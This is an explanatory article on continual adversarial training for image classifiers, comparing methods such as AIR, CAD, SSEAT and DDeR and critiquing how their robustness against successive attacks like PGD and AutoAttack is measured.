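# Continual adversarial training compared with standard continual learning: the privacy and accuracy costs of staying robust to successive attacks

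## What are adversarial training and continual learning?

Continual adversarial training means retraining a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, each time a new kind of attack appears, while trying to preserve its protection against earlier attacks. It combines two older lines of research. Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on inputs deliberately altered to fool it. Continual learning is the study of how a neural network can learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, as neural networks are notably prone to do.

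Suppose a company deploys a classifier trained to withstand one attack. Some months later, somebody publishes a different attack that defeats it, so the company retrains the classifier on examples of the new attack. The classifier now resists the new attack better but becomes more vulnerable to the first one again. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) tested this with sequences of two and three attacks and reported forgetting in every order tried. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) reported the same effect in a pilot study with another network design and a partly different set of attacks.

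### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A perturbation budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to change each number by at most 8, so 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. (The budget is divided by 255 because researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.) This is about 3% of the full range, and a person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees the same cat. If a change within the budget makes a classifier that labelled the original correctly answer "dog", the altered image is an adversarial example. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, gives 8/255 as the standard benchmark setting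 on CIFAR-10.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. A classifier labeled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Changing each pixel value by 0.007, too little to see, made it label the same photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes are enough. An attacker who shifts every input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total will raise it by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Larger images have more inputs, so the same ε has a larger effect on them. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, εn is about 96, so the total rises as much as if the attacker had changed 96 colour values of average weight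 by their full range. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers design them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this also makes them vulnerable to small changes.

An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each value. Other budgets, commonly ℓ2 or ℓ1, limit the overall size of the change across the image. A model trained to resist attacks under one kind of budget can still do badly against attacks under another.

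### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an image and y is its correct label. δ is a perturbation added to the image, and 𝒮 is the set of all perturbations that the budget allows. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for this model on this image. The 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The defender solves the outer minimum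 by choosing parameters that keep the average as low as possible.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice training alternates between two steps. For each small batch of images, the program runs an attack on the current model to produce altered images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those images with their correct labels. The attack has to run again for every batch because the altered images become less effective as the model changes.

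Any method of finding a damaging δ can fill the inner slot. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does it in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, meaning the direction in which each colour value should move to make the model more wrong, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

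Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 inside a budget of 8, and used 20 steps for their hardest test. Both are white-box attacks because they need full access to the model.

The choice between one step and many turned out to matter enormously. These are the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured for their larger CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8:

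| Training | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples scored almost perfectly against FGSM but classified nothing correctly under PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow range of alterations that a single step produces. Both attacks had the same budget, so a "new" attack can be just a better search through the same set of image changes, without making larger or stranger ones. PGD training held up far better but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points.

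The formula also protects only against the set 𝒮 that the defender chose, and real attackers can use another. *Auto-ART* cites MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that covered 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths. Measured by each model's worst result across the attacks, robustness was below random guessing.

Adversarial training remains the dominant defence, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), and the leading entries on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, use variations of it.

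That leaderboard uses AutoAttack, an attack intended more for testing models than for training them. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because many published defences had failed when properly attacked. Ordinary PGD can fail because its step size suits the model badly, or because the model is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. The user has no settings to tune, so a poor choice of settings can't weaken the attack. In tests on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly always lower than the original papers had reported. *Robust Deep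 Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) counts 49 deterministic defences in that test, eight of which lost more than 30 percentage points. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it is sensible to treat any robustness figure based on weaker attacks as an upper estimate.

### Forgetting, and the three settings of continual learning

Retraining a network on a new attack weakens its protection against old ones mainly because of how networks learn in general. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters. Training on something new moves those parameters to wherever the new loss is lowest, and nothing in the procedure keeps them near the values that suited the old material. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the damage was severe even after a little new training, and called it catastrophic. Some researchers in the 1980s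 had expected it to be mild because they thought many small adjustments would mostly cancel out. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that the same network can learn the old and new tasks well if it sees them mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) gives a more specific explanation of forgetting, which is that updates for a new task tend to line up with the directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply. Training on the new task therefore acts like an adversarial attack on the old knowledge, except that it changes the model's parameters instead of an image.

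How hard the problem is depends on what exactly arrives in sequence. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish these settings:

- In task-incremental learning the model always knows, even in use, which task it faces. Learning the piano and then the violin is their kind of example, as nobody confuses the two instruments. The model can keep separate parts for separate tasks.
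- In domain-incremental learning the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a classifier must recognise the same objects indoors and later outdoors. The model does not learn which condition applies to a given input.
- In class-incremental learning new answers keep arriving. A model that learned cats and dogs first and cows and horses later must tell all four apart, including a cat from a cow, although it never saw those two together in training.

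When a classifier faces a sequence of attacks, the classes it chooses from stay the same, so Zhou and Hua place this problem closest to the domain-incremental setting. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adeversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (Kwon and Kim, 2023) applies adversarial training to a different setting, in which new classes arrive at each stage but the attacks do not change.

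### The main remedies

Replay is the most direct remedy. The developer keeps some past examples in a replay buffer and mixes them into later training, which then minimises the loss on current data plus the loss on replayed data. Pseudo-replay instead uses substitutes made from current data or by a generative model.

Regularisation adds a penalty for changing the model and leaves the data unchanged. The usual version estimates how much each parameter mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. These estimates are hard to get right because the relationship between a single parameter and the network's behaviour is so complex.

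Distillation instead penalises changes in the model's behaviour. The developer keeps a copy of the old model, feeds the same inputs to both versions, and penalises the new one when its outputs differ from the old one's. In the variant called learning without forgetting, these inputs are the current training images, so the developer doesn't need to store old ones. Van de Ven and colleagues note that this tends to work when old and new inputs have a similar structure, but is not guaranteed to work otherwise. This is mildly encouraging for sequences of attacks, because the old and new inputs are altered versions of the same sort of photographs.

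The last option is to give each task its own parameters. Learning a new task then doesn't overwrite the parameters for earlier ones, but the defender must choose which parameters to use for each input without being told which attack to expect.

In their 2022 comparison van de Ven and colleagues tried these strategies on Split CIFAR-100, a test in which a network learns 100 classes of images in ten groups, one group after another. The figures are average accuracy on ordinary, unattacked images after the last group:

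| Strategy | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Parameter regularisation (elastic weight consolidation) | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Distillation on current images (learning without forgetting) | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| A separate network for each group | 76.8% | n/a | n/a |
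| Joint training on everything at once | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

Almost any continual learning method works when the model is given the identity of the task, but without it, storing old images works clearly better than regularisation or distillation. These results don't directly measure robustness to attacks, but they show why keeping old data is useful.

### Two complaints about the existing methods

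Wang, Wang and Qian begin their September 2025 paper by briefly criticizing earlier work on continual adversarial training. Some methods, they write, store training data from earlier stages and replay it, and "this raises privacy concerns". Others combine data augmentation (random alterations and blends of the current images) with distillation to refine the model's decision boundaries, but these methods "often lead to performance trade-offs".

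In their introduction, Wang and colleagues criticise different methods for privacy and for performance. For privacy, they cite two replay methods, Continual Adversarial Defense (2023) and Sustainable Self-Evolution Adversarial Training (SSEAT, 2024), the second of which they co-authored. For performance, they cite only Zhou and Hua's Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR). Despite its name, AIR stores no past images. It makes pseudo-replay data by adding noise to the current adversarial examples and blending them with one another, and it distils from the previous model. Zhou and Hua gave privacy and legal limits on access to old data as one reason for this design. Later, Wang and colleagues describe AIR and SSEAT together and say that "these works" have high storage requirements and privacy issues, which hardly fits AIR because it stores no past data.

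Both complaints are plausible, but the introduction gives no measurements to support either. The paper's main experiments cover accuracy under attack, accuracy on clean images, memory use, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of computation. None tests whether an outsider could learn anything about the stored images, for instance by membership inference (working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data). Zhou and Hua concede that AIR loses some accuracy on new attacks, but AIR is missing from the main comparison tables in the paper containing these complaints.

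## How does a sequence of attacks differ from a sequence of new classes?

Replay and distillation come from ordinary continual learning, where a common test is to teach a classifier new classes in stages. They also seem like natural remedies for a classifier trained against new attacks in stages, because it forgets too. The two kinds of sequence differ in several ways, some of which make the defender's job easier and some much harder.

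### Fixed labels and near copies

When new classes arrive, the network has to tell apart classes that it was never trained on together, such as cats and cows. A sequence of attacks doesn't pose this difficulty, because only the images change. On CIFAR-10, the network trains on the same ten classes together at every stage, so it can use one output layer throughout.

Attacks also change the inputs in a limited way. An attacked photograph of a cat is a near copy of the clean original, whereas a photograph of a horse has no particular connection to the cats that a network learned earlier. Zhou and Hua base their method on this similarity, treating every attacked image as a neighbour of its original. They argue that a defender may therefore not need a large memory or elaborate prior knowledge to produce replay data.

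An attacked image can be "near" the original in meaning without being near it in pixel values, though. In *Position*, a paper urging researchers to build defences that can recover from new attacks, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) list attacks that shift colours, warp the picture, imitate bad weather or change one small patch by any amount. A person still recognises what the picture shows, but the pixel values may be far from the original ones. The network can also represent two images very differently even when they look alike to a person. When Zhou and Hua plotted the internal features of an ordinary adversarially trained network, they found that it tended to put FGSM and PGD versions of the same class in different clusters. They think this partly explains the forgetting, since learning the new cluster does nothing to keep the old one in place.

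### An adversary can go back to an old attack

In ordinary continual learning, old material may or may not come up again. Van de Ven and colleagues allow for this in their general framework by giving each context (their word for a source of data, such as indoor photographs) a probability of supplying the next observation. Those probabilities normally don't depend on the model's weak points. An attacker, by contrast, can look for the weak points and choose an attack that exploits them. If retraining against a colour-shifting attack has weakened a classifier's protection against PGD, a sensible attacker will go back to PGD.

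Dai, Xiang and colleagues define K(t) as the set of attack types the attacker knows at time t. This set can only grow, so K(t₁) ⊆ K(t₂) whenever t₁ is earlier than t₂. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) also assumes that known attacks remain available to an adversary at test time.

This also affects which errors count. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) contrasts two ways to combine a model's errors under several attack types. The average shows the trade-offs between types most clearly, but the error against an adversary who picks the worst type for each image is a more natural measure for security. Union accuracy follows the second approach. Dai, Xiang and colleagues also define a combined loss for an attacker who applies several alterations to the same image one after another. They consider the worst-case and combined losses more realistic than the average for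 security-critical uses.

Attackers also don't announce which method they used. This doesn't matter to a classifier with one shared set of parameters, because the correct label is the same under any attack, but it does matter to a defence with separate parameters for each attack, which has to choose among them. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves for a toy task that examples from different attack types follow different distributions, so a program could sometimes infer the type from the input. But that program would also have to withstand attacks, a point Dai, Xiang and colleagues make about detectors for new attacks.

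### Three ways of framing the task

Researchers disagree about which of the three standard settings a sequence of attacks belongs to. Van de Ven and colleagues define the settings by the function that the model has to learn. Let 𝒳 be the set of possible images, 𝒴 the set of classes and 𝒞 the set of contexts, which here are the attacks:

- Task-incremental: 𝒳 × 𝒞 → 𝒴. The model receives the image together with the identity of the attack and returns the class.
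- Domain-incremental: 𝒳 → 𝒴. The model receives only the image and returns the class.
- Class-incremental: 𝒳 → 𝒞 × 𝒴. The model receives only the image and has to work out both the attack and the class.

Zhou and Hua place their task closest to the domain-incremental setting, but their formal definition makes the attack's identity available in both training and testing, which would make the task incremental by task under the standard definitions. The mismatch probably matters little for AIR, which uses a single shared classifier and has no term for the attack's identity in its training loss. It would matter a great deal for a defence that trained a separate network for each attack, because such a defence would forget nothing if it were always told which attack it faced.

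Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, a paper they revised in 2025, chose the class-incremental framing. Their system, CAD, treats "cat under attack 1" and "cat under attack 2" as different classes. If there are N classes and a training image of class y comes from attack i, its new label is

$$y^{i}=y+N\times i$$

CIFAR-10 has N = 10 classes, and cats are class 3, counting from 0. A cat image altered by the first attack keeps label 3, one altered by the second gets label 13, and one altered by the third gets 23. After nine attacks, the classifier has 90 outputs. The predicted class is the remainder when the label of the highest-scoring output is divided by N, so 3, 13 and 23 all mean "cat".

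This relabelling lets CAD borrow techniques from class-incremental learning. For example, it freezes the feature extractor and trains only the new outputs each time an attack appears. But its problem is easier than real class-incremental learning. CAD must still tell a cat from a cow, but it can confuse a cat under one attack with a cat under another without making an error, because both labels have the same remainder.

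Wang, Wang and Qian call their task "analogous to task-incremental learning". The analogy applies only to training, because task-incremental learning also requires the task's identity to be known in use, whereas their system receives the type of attack only during training. The system has a pool of shared expert modules and, for each attack, a separate router, a small layer that controls how the experts are combined. Because nobody identifies the attack in use, another network, the Adversarial Sentinel Network, assigns each image to a router. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss arrangements like this under domain-incremental learning, where they note that a model can have context-specific parts if it first identifies the context, though this is not necessarily the most efficient approach. A new router doesn't overwrite an old one, but the sentinel may send an image to the wrong router.

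Domain-incremental learning best describes a deployed defence's task, because the defence receives only an image and must predict its class. Results that depend on knowing which attack was used shouldn't be carried over to this setting.

### Attack data depends on the model

The difference with the largest practical consequences has no counterpart in class-incremental learning. A photograph of a cat remains a photograph of a cat however often the developer retrains the classifier, so an old photograph is as useful for replay as it ever was. An adversarial example, on the other hand, exploits the weaknesses of one particular model. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, make this explicit by writing an attack as a function of the image x, its label y and the model h:

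$$P_C(x,y,h)=\arg\max_{x'\in C(x)}\ell\big(h(x'),y\big)$$

Here C(x) is the set of altered images that the attack allows, and ℓ is the loss. If the model h changes, the same attack on the same photograph generally produces a different altured image. Zhou and Hua, and also Wang, Wang and Qian, instead define each attack in the sequence by a set of labelled images. This notation is standard in continual learning, but it doesn't show that the altered images depend on the model.

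A classifier with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the effect. It classifies correctly when the score w·x (each input times its weight, added up) is positive. The clean example is x = (1, 1), and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.5. With weights w = (2, −1), the clean example scores 1. The attacker lowers the first input and raises the second to get (0.5, 1.5), which scores 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the attack succeeds.

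The defender stores (0.5, 1.5) and retrains, and the weights become (−1, 2). The stored example now scores −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, higher than the clean example's score of 1. This doesn't show that the model resists the attack, because the attacker can run the same attack again on the new weights. The attack now raises the first input and lowers the second, and the resulting (1.5, 0.5) scores −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the updated model is as vulnerable as the old one.

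A defender could have done better. With weights (1, 1), the worst that the attacker can do is to lower both inputs to 0.5, and the score is still 1:

| Weights | Clean (1, 1) | Stored attack (0.5, 1.5) | Fresh attack on these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5, from (0.5, 1.5) |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5, from (1.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1, from (0.5, 0.5) |

The stored example gives the defender no reason to prefer the third row to the second row. Replaying it can teach the model to resist that one alteration but not the attack, and a vulnerable model can look safe when tested on it.

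Updating a real network can also change which attacks it resists. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer replaces one robust image classifier with a better one. They generated the attack separately for each model and looked for "robustness negative flips", images on which the old model withstood its attack but the new model did not. They found flips even when the new model was more robust overall. The updates didn't add new attacks, so the result doesn't measure forgetting in an attack sequence. But it shows that a defender can't assume a new model will resist attacks on every image where the old one did.

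In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether old adversarial examples still work on an updated model. They split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and created image alterations using the model that had learned only the first group. Each alteration was meant to make the model give one particular wrong answer, such as "skyscraper". They then tested the same alterations after the model learned each later group. The success rate of one typical attack stayed above 20% for no more than 30 added classes. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to drift in how the model represents the old classes, which changes both the direction and the size of the alteration needed to produce the intended wrong answer.

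The decline depended on the training method. Averaged over all ten stages, a momentum version of FGSM reached its target 7.3% of the time when the developer fine-tuned the model on each new group, and 44.2% of the time with PodNet, which uses distillation to hold the new model close to the old one. Staying close to the old model may not fully explain the difference, because the figure was only 17.9% with iCaRL, which also uses distillation. The 7.3% figure is also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned model had forgotten so much that it classified only 26.2% of clean images correctly.

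An attacker can also design adversarial examples to keep working as the model learns. Liu and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 50.1% on CIFAR-100 across nine training methods, against 32.5% for the best of six existing attacks. These figures probably overstate how harmless the old examples became, because the study left out attacks that accept any wrong answer. An image altered to be classified as "skyscraper" may fail to get that label but still get another wrong one. Liu and colleagues also used a budget of 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, and their model was learning new classes rather than new defences. The study is good evidence that adversarial examples become less effective as a model learns, but it doesn't measure how quickly that happens under continual adversarial training.

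CAD avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and training data but doesn't know about the defence. It keeps the target model fixed and adds a separate defence model beside it. Every attack is therefore computed against the same target, and old attack examples stay current. An attacker who learned of the defence could compute attacks against the whole system, and the stored examples would then become outdated, as they do in other methods. Wang, Ling and colleagues consider their setting more practical than the white-box setting of Zhou and Hua, which they question partly because accuracy in it is poor. Poor accuracy shows that white-box attacks are hard to withstand, but it gives no reason to think that attackers won't use them.

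### What the defender has to work with

How much stale examples matter depends on what the defender has. A defender who knows how the old attacks work, and still has the clean training images and their labels, can run any old attack on the current model whenever it needs retraining, without storing any attacked images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues fine-tune their models this way. One of their strategies uses whichever known attack gives the highest loss on each image. Another picks one attack at random for each batch, favouring those against which the model has recently done worst. Both strategies create fresh examples by rerunning the attacks, which takes computing time. The defender also has to keep the clean images, which may be just as private as attacked ones.

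Zhou and Hua's main experiments used the FGSM and PGD attacks. Both algorithms are public, and adversarial training starts from clean images, so even a defender who had lost the old attack data could in principle rerun the old attack on the current images.

Other defenders have only the altered inputs that reach the deployed system. Dai, Xiang and colleagues call the ability to recover under these conditions adversarial resilience, and they explain why it is difficult. The defender lacks the correct labels, which ordinary adversarial training needs, and the clean originals, which some common variants need. The defender also has to learn from very few examples, although adversarial training usually takes many. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can feed it misleading ones, which is called poisoning. An attacker can also benefit from waiting, because a model that keeps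 updating on clean inputs may gradually lose the robustness it started with.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a detector could pick out suspicious inputs for a person to label, or a generative model could reconstruct the clean originals. The detector or generative model would also have to resist attack.

CAD's defender is somewhere in between. For each new attack, it receives ten correctly labeled examples per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. Wang, Ling and colleagues imagine that these come from web crawlers, a security department and users. The defender also has the full training set and complete knowledge of the initial attack. It doesn't have the algorithms behind the later attacks, so it can't produce new examples of them, and its only record of each one is the captured examples or some summary of them.

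### Continual adaptive robustness

Full resilience is hard to achieve, so Dai, Xiang and colleagues proposed a simpler goal, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns over time how each new attack works. In their example, a company has already deployed its model when a research group publishes a new type of attack or its own security team finds one.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues state the goal in a compact form. Let T(P) be the time at which the defender learns of attack P. The attacks known at time t, and the loss of a model h at that time, are

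$$K(t)=\{P : T(P)\le t\},\qquad L_t(h)=\underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{P\,\in\,K(t)}\,\ell\big(h(x_P),\,y\big)\Big],\quad x_P=P(x,y,h)$$

The maximum means that each image counts at its worst over every attack known so far. Old attacks never leave the set, and the program computes all of them against the current model. The definition then fixes two loss tolerances, with 0 < δ_known < δ_unknown, and a grace period Δt. A defence achieves continual adaptive robustness if the model h_t in use at each time t > 0 meets these conditions:

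- If the defender learned of any attack less than Δt ago, the loss is at most δ_unknown.
- Otherwise, the loss is at most δ_known.

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is the share of images misclassified, and that the tolerance is 80% during a 14-day grace period and 50% after it. A new attack becomes known on day 100. Until day 114, the model must classify at least 20% of images correctly under the worst of all known attacks, including the new one. From day 114, it must classify at least 50% correctly. The looser limit applies as soon as the attack is discovered, before anyone has had time to retrain the model, so the original model needs some resistance to attacks it was not trained on.

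The three numbers trade off against one another. A company could retrain from scratch on all known attacks each time, but this is slow and needs a long grace period. Or it could train one model to generalise as widely as possible and never update it. It would then spend no time on updates, but it would have to accept a much higher δ_known, because such models don't reach high robustness across many attacks.

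The definition has some gaps. If new attacks arrive less than Δt apart, the stricter limit never takes effect. During the grace period, the looser limit also applies to old attacks, so the model may temporarily lose protection it already had. The 2024 paper's definition of full resilience held earlier attacks to the lower tolerance even when a new one had just appeared. That definition and the 2024 version of continual adaptive robustness also set a separate limit on errors on clean images, which the 2025 version lacks. The robust limit does imply a limit on clean errors, because an attack that may leave an image unchanged does at least as much damage as no attack, but in the illustration that would allow the model to get half of all clean images wrong.

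Standard continual learning, as van de Ven and colleagues define it, gives the learner free access to data from the current stage but not from earlier ones. In continual adaptive robustness, the defender may use the whole training set and every known attack at every update, and the hard part is restoring protection before the grace period ends. A method can therefore do well at continual adaptive robustness while keeping all its old data, which is the practice behind the privacy complaint.

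## How is protection against a sequence of attacks measured?

Published figures for what looks like the same test can differ by more than 30 percentage points. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SSEAT, reports 78.04% accuracy under PGD for a baseline trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training. Zhou and Hua measured 42.6% to 44.9% under PGD for a classifier trained on all their attacks jointly, which should come close to the best a sequential method can do. Both teams used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They differed in how they made the attacked images, which matters more than any other choice in the test.

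### Five test protocols

In a white-box test, the attack program uses the model being tested to compute a new alteration of each image. In a black-box test, the attacker can't see inside that model, so attackers commonly compute the alterations on a substitute model and hope they also fool the tested one. CAD's setting lies between these two, with an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Wang, Ling and colleagues call it gray-box.

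The table compares the main tests of five methods. RCRT stands for regularized continual robust training, the method of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues.

| Method | Attacks in the test | Model the attacks target | Network and data | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | FGSM and 10-step PGD | The model under test | Wide ResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under each attack |
| SSEAT | Five at a time, from a pool of about a dozen | Black-box, source model not named | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (1,000 test images) | Accuracy under each attack |
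| CAD | PGD and eight later attacks | The undefended classifier | Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy at each stage, average over attacks so far |
| RCRT | Full AutoAttack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, 20-step attacks that warp or recolour the image | The model under test | Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Each attack, average, union |
| DDeR | FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool | Not stated | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | Accuracy under each attack, union in one experiment |

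Even results in the same table can come from different protocols. Wang, Ling and colleagues compared CAD with several adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet-100. They tested those classifiers under black-box attacks instead of the gray-box attacks used for CAD, because the gray-box setting makes no sense when the defended model is itself the attacker's target. CAD scored between 81.9% and 83.7% on the nine attacks, and the best adversarially trained classifier scored between 69.3% and 71.8%. Because the attack conditions differed, the 12-point gap doesn't measure how much better CAD is.

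Accuracy on an attack can be measured straight after the model trains on it, to see how well the model learned to resist it, or at the end of the sequence, to see how much of that resistance remains. Wang, Ye and colleagues test SSEAT only at the end, which they consider more practical than testing after every update.

Results can also depend on the order of the attacks. Zhou and Hua ran their sequences both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and criticised CAD's evaluation for neglecting order. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer method from the group behind SSEAT and DDeR on ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, and its supplementary materials add runs with the attacks in different orders.

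### Why PGD accuracy can be 78% or 43%

Differences in the network are unlikely to explain the gap. SSEAT's ResNet18 is much smaller than Zhou and Hua's Wide ResNet, and larger networks usually do better in adversarial training. The small test set doesn't explain it either. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move a figure of 78% by about 2.6 points either way, but the gap is at least 33 points. (The noise does matter for comparisons within the SSEAT paper. SSEAT's own accuracy under PGD was 78.35%, ahead of ordinary PGD training by the equivalent of about three images in a thousand.)

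The 78% figure is also higher than results elsewhere in the field. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 98 models averaged 53.44% under AutoAttack, and the best reached 75.28%. The comparison is not exact because AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD, but it would be strange for a small network trained with the oldest form of PGD training to outperform the best model on the leaderboard.

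A much more likely explanation is that the attacked images were generated using another model. Wang, Ye and colleagues altered their training and test images with each attack algorithm and reported all results under black-box conditions, and an alteration made for one network may not fool another.

Several of their results fit this explanation. The PGD-trained baseline scored 78.04% under PGD but 71.61% under FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack, as it was in Mądry and colleagues' white-box tests. An attack with many steps can fit the model it was computed on so closely that it works less well on other models, which would make PGD the weaker attack here.

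The size of the attack also made surprisingly little difference. When Wang, Ye and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 32/255, SSEAT's accuracy under PGD fell only from 78.4% to 76.7%. Clean accuracy changed slightly too, so they probably retrained the model for each budget, but retraining could hardly offset a fourfold increase. By comparison, DDeR's accuracy fell from 55.78% to 27.66% when Wang, Wang and Qian doubled a PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255.

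In a test of how much training data SSEAT needs, the version trained on 1,000 attacked images per stage classified 92.13% of PGD images correctly but only 78.80% of clean ones. An attack should lower a classifier's accuracy, so the PGD attack was not working here. Like the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which also did better on attacked images than on clean ones, SSEAT may have learned to recognise the particular alterations in its training data without becoming much harder to attack.

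The clearest demonstration of the effect is a single CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhou and Hua trained jointly on PGD and AutoAttack in *Supplementary Material for “Defense without Forgetting”*. It scored 40.89% under PGD and 74.50% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack would normally be the harder test, since it contains two improved versions of PGD, but here its images came from a separate ResNet18 and never changed, while the PGD images were computed afresh against the classifier being tested. Zhou and Hua describe attacks frozen in this way as "relatively simple".

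Zhou and Hua also tested AutoAttack on models that had not trained on its images. AIR scored about 29%, and a model with ordinary PGD training scored 34.71%. They don't state which model these attacks targeted, but one classifier in the same test fell to 0.17%, which would be very surprising if the images had been generated against another network. Within these experiments, accuracy under "AutoAttack" therefore ranges from near zero to 75%, depending on how the model was trained and tested.

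Black-box tests are useful because many attackers can't inspect the model they want to fool. But the results apply only to images from the source tested, and an attacker who finds a better substitute model, or steals the real one, may do far more damage.

### Is 68% under AutoAttack on ImageNet plausible?

Wang, Wang and Qian report that DDeR correctly classified 70.34% of clean ImageNet-1K images and 68.49% under AutoAttack, a drop of 1.85 percentage points.

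No model on the leaderboard matches DDeR's result. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's collection average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack, a drop of more than 26 points. The most robust of them falls from 78.80% to 62.12%. These results are for a perturbation budget of 4/255, while Wang, Wang and Qian used 8/255 for FGSM and PGD, and apparently for AutoAttack too. DDeR would therefore beat the most robust of these models by six points against an attack with twice the budget.

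A new design such as DDeR could in principle be that good, but we can't judge whether it is without knowing which model the test attacks targeted, and the paper doesn't say. It describes training and test data generated with each attack method, which may mean the images were made in advance, but the wording is ambiguous.

The results are better evidence of whether the attacks were white-box. DDeR did slightly better under AutoAttack (68.49%) than under PGD (67.38%), but in a white-box test it should normally do worse under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under CW (68.53%) and DeepFool (69.79%) is also suspiciously high. These two attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, and the paper's settings for them include no perturbation budget. With no limit on the change, white-box versions should fool almost any classifier on almost every image.

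For comparison, Wang, Wang and Qian tested a version of the model without any of DDeR's components. It scored 49.33% on clean images and 50.38% under AutoAttack. Standard AutoAttack does not try to alter images the model already gets wrong and counts them as errors, so accuracy under a standard white-box run cannot exceed clean accuracy. This result is the clearest sign that the 50.38% did not come from such a run.

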